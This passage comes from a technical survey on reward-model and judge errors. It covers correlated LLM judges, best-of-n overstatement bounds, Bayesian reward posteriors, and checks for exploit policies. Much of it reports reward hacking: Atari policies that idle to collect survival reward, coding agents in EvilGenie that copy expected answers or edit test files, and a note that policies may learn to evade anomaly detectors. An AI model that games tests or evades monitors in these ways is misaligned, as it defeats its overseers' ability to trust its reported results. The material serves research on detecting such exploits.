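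### The effective number of judges

If all judges have the same error variance and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel's average is as accurate as that of

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Four judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 1.4. A hundred such judges count as 1.66, and no number can exceed 1/ρ ≈ 1.67.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for nine independent judges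 was less than one. The judges all chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

### How searching makes it worse

The variance describes a typical answer, but best-of-n selection picks an unusual one. Afrin and Shihab ask how far the panel's average score overstates the quality of the answer it selects from K candidates.

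Let z_k be the error of the panel's average on candidate k. They assume that the errors are *sub-Gaussian*, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Formally, the expected value of exp(λ z_k) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. For the largest of the K errors and any λ > 0, it follows that

exp(λ E[max z_k]) ≤ E[exp(λ max z_k)] ≤ Σ_k E[exp(λ z_k)] ≤ K exp(λ²v/2)

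Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max z_k] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[max z_k] ≤ √(2v log K)

The selected answer's error can't exceed the largest error, so the same bound applies to the expected overstatement, apart from the constant offset. The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice as large. The table shows the bound on overstatement when each judge has an error variance of 1:

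| Candidates | One judge | Four judges, ρ = 0.6 | Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.6 | Four independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.44 |
| 1,024 | 3.72 | 3.12 | 2.88 | 1.86 |

When the judges' errors are correlated, enlarging the panel from four judges to infinitely many barely lowers the bound, and a larger search soon cancels the gain. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't solve this, because it doesn't remove the error the judges share.

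These are upper limits. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality at most 12%.

The overstatement grows slowly with K only if large errors are rare enough, and exploits may violate this assumption. In the earlier case, one answer in 1,000 is an exploit. Suppose every judge gives it 10 undeserved points and scores the other answers with almost no error. The variance is then only about 0.1, so the formula would put the overstatement at 1.2 or less for 1,000 candidates. But there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate is an exploit, so the expected largest error is about 6.3. Afrin and Shihab warn that a measured variance can be severely optimistic for errors of this kind.

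Their guarantee also holds when each new candidate depends on earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred on zero and sub-Gaussian given those scores. Training can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers that the judges overrate. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model against several evaluators at once. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose, then fell, while the combined reward kept increasing. The model had found templates for bad reasoning that most evaluators endorsed.

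### Audits of real judges

Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four reward models from three model families on answers by two small language models. The four counted as about 1.5 independent judges. With 32 candidates, using the panel of four instead of a single judge reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

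The figure of 1.5 may be too low because Afrin and Shihab used another reward model to measure true quality. They prove that if this *anchor* has independent errors with variance τ², the measured covariance between every pair of judges rises by τ², just as it would if the judges shared an error. Four independent judges with an error variance of 1, measured against an anchor with the same error variance, would appear to have a correlation of 0.5 and count as only 1.6 independent judges. But if the anchor shares the judges' errors, the measurement misses part of the real shared error, and the figure may be too high.

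Two anchors with independent errors would solve the problem. Comparing the judges' errors measured against one anchor with those measured against the other cancels out the anchors' own errors. This worked in simulation, but independent anchors are hard to find. On open-ended prompts, the scores of two reward models from different families had a correlation of −0.21.

A second audit avoided the problem by using mathematics problems with known answers. Five judges selected from 32 candidate answers for each of 120 test problems, 44 of which had at least one correct candidate. The plain average selected a correct answer for 12 problems. Three alternatives (taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting judges by their error covariances) each got 13, a method that models shared influences on the judges got 11, and the best single judge got 9. None of these differences from the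 plain average was statistically reliable. With so few correct answers, the test could easily have missed a useful improvement from weighting. Averaged over all panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate, a guaranteed limit on the selected answer's error that doesn't assume sub-Gaussian errors. It requires scores within a fixed range and estimates the variance from pairs of answers to the same prompt. With 80 pairs, the median variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and number of candidates, the limit was no better than the one implied by the range of the scores alone. A useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

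### From judges to sampled reward functions

The split into shared and individual errors carries over to a posterior over rewards. If V is a policy's true return and w̄ the average of the sampled weights, the error of one sample is

w · Φ_π − V = (w̄ · Φ_π − V) + (w − w̄) · Φ_π

The first term is the same for all samples. The second term averages zero, and its standard deviation is the posterior spread. The proof also applies to policies instead of answers, because many different sets of true returns are compatible with the same sampled returns.

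A posterior, however, rests on a further assumption of the kind the proof allows, namely that the features, the prior and the model of the labels are all correct. If they are, the true reward function behaves like one more draw from the posterior. The typical size of the shared error then equals the posterior spread, and the true return falls below the 5% lower bound only 5% of the time. Disagreement among a panel of judges has no such link to their shared error. In Bayesian REX the link is weak, because a relevant feature may be missing and the likelihood treats 66 dependent labels as independent evidence.

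Even samples from a perfect posterior count as only a few independent judges, because their errors share a term. The errors of two samples are w_1 · Φ_π − V and w_2 · Φ_π − V, where V is the policy's true return. If V varies as much as the sampled returns do, it contributes half of each error's variance, so the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The 9,750 samples in the Atari experiments would then count as about two independent judges. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the 5% lower bound but doesn't reduce the shared error.

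If the frozen network lacks a feature, every sample lacks it too. Separately trained models, such as the members of an ensemble, can at least learn different features.

The search bound is the hardest part to transfer. Choosing the best of K finished policies resembles choosing the best of K answers, but a small shared error per frame adds up to a very large one over an Atari run of 100,000 frames, so large errors are probably much more common than the bound assumes. For a policy trained on the learned reward, K doesn't even have a clear value, because training adjusts the policy gradually instead of drawing candidates from a fixed distribution.

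## Deciding whether a flagged policy is an exploit or a good unfamiliar one

A low bound marks behaviour that the evidence doesn't cover. This includes exploits but also play that is better than anything in the recordings, so somebody still has to find out whether the behaviour is bad.

### A false alarm in Breakout

The MAP policy in Breakout is the clearest example of a good policy with a poor lower bound. Its average game score was 401, about ten times that of the best saved agent. Brown and colleagues found that it had the highest mean return of the six policies they tested, at 98.2, but by far the lowest 5% lower bound, at −370.2. Ranking by lower bound would have placed it below the no-op policy, which never scores but had a bound of 1.0.

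This is probably because the best demonstration scored only 32 points, and no demonstrator hit the top layers of bricks. The ranking therefore could not rule out reward functions under which a player should hit only the lower bricks.

The policy's return could be far above its mean as well as far below it. If the sampled returns are roughly normally distributed, their 95th percentile is about 567, forty times D's mean. But a high 95th percentile doesn't rule out an exploit either. In Beam Rider, the no-op policy, which never scores, had a lower bound of −1,557 and, by the same approximation, a 95th percentile of about 1,760. The first policy plays very well, yet both have a moderately high mean and a very wide range on either side of it.

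### Why the best policy can look risky

More accurate sampling would not remove this problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, includes a test on 100 random 8-by-8 grids in which the assumptions behind the posterior were true by design. Each square's reward came from a normal distribution with mean −1 and, apparently, standard deviation 3, which the inference also used as its prior. The demonstrator chose actions by Ramachandran and Amir's formula with β = 2. Each grid had five demonstrations of five steps, so the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares.

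The test compared three ways to estimate the posterior:

- ValueWalk, the sampler of Bajgar and colleagues, takes a random walk through Q-values instead of reward functions. It serves as the reference because, with enough computing time, its samples come from the true posterior.
- AVRIL, from Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fits an approximate distribution over rewards and learns a policy at the same time.
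- QVIRL, the new method, fits a normal distribution over the Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it.

ValueWalk and QVIRL both rely on the fact that rewards follow from Q-values in one step:

R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ × average of max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′)

where the average runs over the possible next states s′. In a world of 144 squares, ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for the original Bayesian method. It is still slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks, it took between 2 and 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. AVRIL's weakness is that it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, which makes the distribution over rewards too narrow.

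Each method gave every square an interval that should contain the true reward 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it for 89% of squares and QVIRL's for 90%, but AVRIL's for only 52%.

The next table shows scores for several policies under ValueWalk's posterior. Scores range from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the best possible one. The last column is the CVaR at the 10% level.

| Policy | True return | Mean under the posterior | Average of the worst tenth |
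|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Trained on ValueWalk's mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Trained on QVIRL's mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Trained cautiously on AVRIL's posterior | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

Both measures put the other four policies in the right order but rank the best one too low. On the worst-tenth average, it falls below a policy that earns little more than a third as much. The best policy goes wherever the true rewards are high, including squares the demonstrator never visited, and the posterior gives many of those squares a substantial chance of a negative reward. Policies trained on the posterior tend to avoid such squares.

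### Why good calibration does not prevent false alarms

Calibration measures whether the intervals contain the truth often enough, not how narrow they are. Using only the prior would give every square the same interval, from −5.9 to 3.9. About 90% of the true rewards would fall inside it, so the estimate would be well calibrated but useless for telling squares apart. ValueWalk's posterior was not much more informative on average. The log density of the true reward was −2.43 under the posterior and would be about −2.52 under the prior.

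A lower bound only has to be below the true return most of the time, so a low score can be valid even when it is far below the true return. Ranking policies by these scores can therefore put an excellent policy last.

The table also gives the policy trained on the posterior's own mean a predicted return of 112.1 and a true return of 75.4. The posterior seems to overrate this policy, but the gap is hard to interpret because the paper sets 0 and 100 separately for each world, using returns under that world's true reward. True returns can't exceed 100 on this scale, but predicted returns can, and they become especially large in worlds where even the best policy earns little.

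For example, suppose two worlds produce the same demonstrations, and a random policy earns 0 in both. The posterior predicts a return of 12 for some policy. In one world the policy earns 18 and the best possible return is 24, while in the other it earns 6 and the best possible return is 8. The prediction is right on average, since 18 and 6 average 12. If returns are rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible return scores 100, the policy's true score is 75 in both worlds, but its predicted score is 50 in one and 150 in the other, an average of 100. The rescaled prediction is therefore 25 points too high on average, even though the original prediction had no average error.

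Comparing 112.1 with 64.0 is safer, because within each world both policies use the same scale.

### Checking a flag

Telling an exploit from a good unfamiliar policy takes evidence from outside the scores, as does detecting errors that all judges share. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a similar result for language models trained with an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for code. The training record alone is not enough to tell whether the checker has accepted wrong answers. They then audit particular accepted answers to check whether they are correct. In their experiments, using these audits to correct training reduced wrong accepted answers and increased correct ones.

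For a flagged policy, the corresponding evidence is a person's judgement of what the policy does. It makes sense to begin with the checks that take the least work:

1. Score all the policies over the same number of frames.
2. Watch several rollouts of the flagged policy.
3. Rank one of its rollouts against the demonstrations and run the sampler again.
4. Score all the policies again, including some that did not contribute a new label.
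5. After retraining a policy on the corrected reward, start again from step 1.

For the first step in Breakout, scaling each policy's scores to 1,000 frames gives the following:

| Policy | Mean per 1,000 frames | 5% lower bound per 1,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| D | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| MAP | 11.2 | −42.2 |
| No-op | 5.9 | 0.1 |

At equal length, the no-op policy loses its high mean, which helps to expose it as an exploit, but the MAP policy still has the lowest bound even though it is a good policy. Scoring the actual first 1,000 frames might give a different result for the MAP policy, because its early play, when most bricks are still in place, probably resembles the demonstrations more than its later play does.

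The spread can show which part of a rollout to watch. Split the run into parts and let Φ_k be the feature sum of part k, so that the parts add up to Φ_π. With C as the covariance of the sampled weights, the share of the variance that comes from part k is

share of part k = (Φ_kᵀ C Φ_π) / (Φ_πᵀ C Φ_π)

The shares add up to 1, though some can be negative. If the largest come from moments when the ball reaches the upper bricks, the viewer knows what made the policy unfamiliar.

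A few seconds of video are enough to distinguish the two Breakout policies, but other cases need more care. If a policy misbehaves in one rollout out of ten, a person has to watch 22 rollouts for a 90% chance of seeing the misbehavior. The viewer also has to look in the right place. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained an agent to control a car joining a highway, with average traffic speed as the reward. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp so that it never slowed the others down, and someone watching only the highway would see smooth traffic.

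### What two labels changed in Breakout

Brown and colleagues tested the third step by adding two rollouts to the 12 demonstrations. They ranked one from the MAP policy above all the demonstrations and one from the no-op policy below them, then ran the sampler again.

| Policy | Mean before | Bound before | Mean after | Bound after | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 |
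| B | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 16 |
| C | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 | 28 |
| D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 41 |
| MAP | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401 |
| No-op | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

Both mistakes disappeared. The MAP policy now has the highest bound, and the no-op policy ranks last on both measures.

The two labels had such a large effect because they concerned what the samples disagreed about. Under the normal approximation, more than a third of the original samples gave the MAP policy a negative return. Ranking its rollout above the demonstrations makes such reward functions extremely improbable. If a reward function gives the rollout a return 10 below that of a single demonstration, the probability of ranking the rollout higher is about 1 in 22,000, and the likelihood includes a comparison with every demonstration. A label on another ordinary game would have ruled out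 far fewer reward functions.

The new scores of the MAP and no-op policies are weak evidence that the samples improved in general, because the sampler had just received the correct ranks of both. The saved agents are a better test. They stayed in the right order, and D's lower bound rose from 45% to 65% of its mean. Testing the new samples on a different exploit, or on a strong policy with another style of play, would have been even more informative.

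The prior is meant to exclude reward functions that give the lowest-ranked recording a negative return. After this repair, that recording comes from the no-op policy, whose mean return is negative, so anyone repeating the repair has to decide what to do about the prior. Brown and colleagues evidently did not apply the rule to the new recording, though they don't discuss the change. Continuing to apply it to the lowest-ranked original demonstration avoids the conflict.

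### Repairing an exploit that nobody had flagged

In Seaquest, the no-op policy had the best scores on both measures, so there was no flag to check. Brown and colleagues added a 3,000-step segment of the no-op policy to the ranked demonstrations and sampled again:

| Policy | Mean before | Bound before | Mean after | Bound after | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.3 | 10.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 339 |
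| B | 53.6 | 24.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 827 |
| C | 56.0 | 25.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 872 |
| D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 888 |
| No-op | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −321.7 | −578.2 | 0 |

The no-op policy dropped to last place. The label also removed most of the reward for staying alive, as D's predicted reward per frame fell by 94%. The remaining reward was more closely related to playing well. D earned only 9% more per frame than A before the repair, but about three times as much as A afterwards.

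The repair had a small drawback. D had ranked just below C, and now it also ranks below B, although it scores 7% more points than B. This is why the fourth step includes policies that the new label was not about.

An added recording of an exploit should be at least as long as the recordings it ranks below. Suppose a reward function gives the same positive reward for every frame. It already scores a 500-step idle segment below a 2,000-step game because the game is longer, so labeling the idle segment as worse provides no evidence against rewarding survival. Ranking a 3,000-step idle segment below a 2,000-step game does contradict that reward function.

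This repair depended on someone suspecting the exploit. Evaluators can routinely check for exploits by scoring a few simple policies in every task, such as doing nothing, hiding or repeating one movement. They should also watch any policy with an implausibly high mean, as the no-op policy had here, even if its lower bound looks good.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) automates part of this search. Its method constructs behaviour that the learned reward scores highly and has a person label it before developers deploy an agent. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the resulting reward model rarely classified a neutral or unsafe state as good, while other methods' reward models wrongly treated moving past the goal as good. The method doesn't need the sampled reward functions to disagree, so it could in principle find an exploit that they all score highly.

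### Checking again after retraining

Correcting a reward removes only the exploits that somebody has found. A new policy trained on the corrected reward may exploit the errors that remain, so the fact that an earlier policy passed the checks is little evidence about the new one. Brown and colleagues report new scores for existing policies after the corrections, but not the behaviour of policies trained on the corrected rewards.

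In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repair a hand-written reward iteratively. They train a policy on the reward, collect preferences between that policy's rollouts and those of a reference policy, learn a correction to add to the reward, and train again.

The correction is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already agrees with the preferences. Where the two disagree, it mainly lowers the reward of the worse rollout instead of raising that of the better one, because most known exploits come from rewards that are too high.

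On a set of reward-hacking tasks, the method matched or beat all the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone. But the preferences were simulated from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people who might overlook an exploit.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare the newly trained policy with the reference policy in every round, whether or not anything looks suspicious. Their method could therefore catch an exploit like the one in Seaquest, provided that training produced it. They do not use a posterior, and they argue that good uncertainty estimates are hard to obtain in complex tasks.

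### Comparing actions with a trusted policy

Another check compares a policy's behavior with that of a policy people already trust, without using the reward. Pan and colleagues built the Polynomaly benchmark for this. They trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards in simulations of traffic and an epidemic. One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and they left out ambiguous cases. A detector receives one trusted policy, which performs acceptably but not as well as possible, and has to identify the problematic ones.

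Their detectors run the unknown policy and regularly compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same state. Two standard formulas, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, measure the difference. The detectors then take the average or the range of these differences over the rollout.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

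| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
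| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and the results don't show how to choose the right one in advance. The tasks also include very few policies. In the first task, seven problematic and three acceptable policies form only 21 pairs, so the difference between 81.0% and 76.2% is a single pair.

Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 score each detector could reach at any threshold, but these scores overstate how well the detectors work. In the first task, flagging all ten policies would catch every problematic one and be right 70% of the time, for an F1 score of 0.82, and none of the three detectors beat that. Across the benchmark, five of the 15 combinations of task and detector did no better than flagging everything.

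Comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy fails in different cases than scoring its returns. Errors in the learned reward don't affect the comparison, so it would probably have caught the no-op policy in Seaquest, which never moves or shoots. But it can produce false alarms. A policy that plays much better than the trusted one must act differently in at least some states, so the MAP policy in Breakout might well look anomalous too. Pan and colleagues add that if developers use such a detector during training, the policy may learn to evade it.

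### Hidden tests and model judges for coding agents

Coding tasks make outside evidence easier to get, because evaluators can run the finished program or read it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first released in November 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems. The agents could read and edit the file of test cases, so they could cheat by copying the expected answers into their programs or changing the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and did not tell the agents about them.

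A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one may be an exploit or an honest attempt with a flaw. Three commercial agents, running 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, produced 14 such programs. Seven were reward hacking, and three were heuristics that worked only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts, so the hidden tests had raised a false alarm. Three of these were too slow, and one missed an unusual case.

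The tests also missed some bad programs. Three heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. Some agents copied only a few expected answers into their programs and failed even the visible tests, so an evaluator who examines only successful programs would overlook this cheating.

Gabor and colleagues also asked language models to read the problem and the finished program and decide whether the agent had cheated. On the 145 problems whose tests matched the problem statement, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program and missed no known case of reward hacking. The legitimate program had an adjustable parameter, which GPT-5 mistook for a heuristic.

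This result is promising for separating exploits from unusual but legitimate work, though the sample is tiny. The judges assessed two of the agents, which had only about four clear cases of reward hacking on these problems. A judge that misses half of all exploits would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. Human reviewers also looked mainly at programs that at least one automatic check had flagged, so they may have missed some exploits.

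On the other nine problems, where the tests contained mistakes or rejected some valid answers, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases, though Gabor and colleagues consider most of these errors debatable. Across all the problems, it missed 16.7% of the known cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other programs. The evaluation organisation METR measured the same miss rate for GPT-5 on more complex tasks, but a higher false alarm rate of 4.6%. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be easier to recognise in short contest programs than in large code bases, where model judges performed substantially worse on another benchmark.
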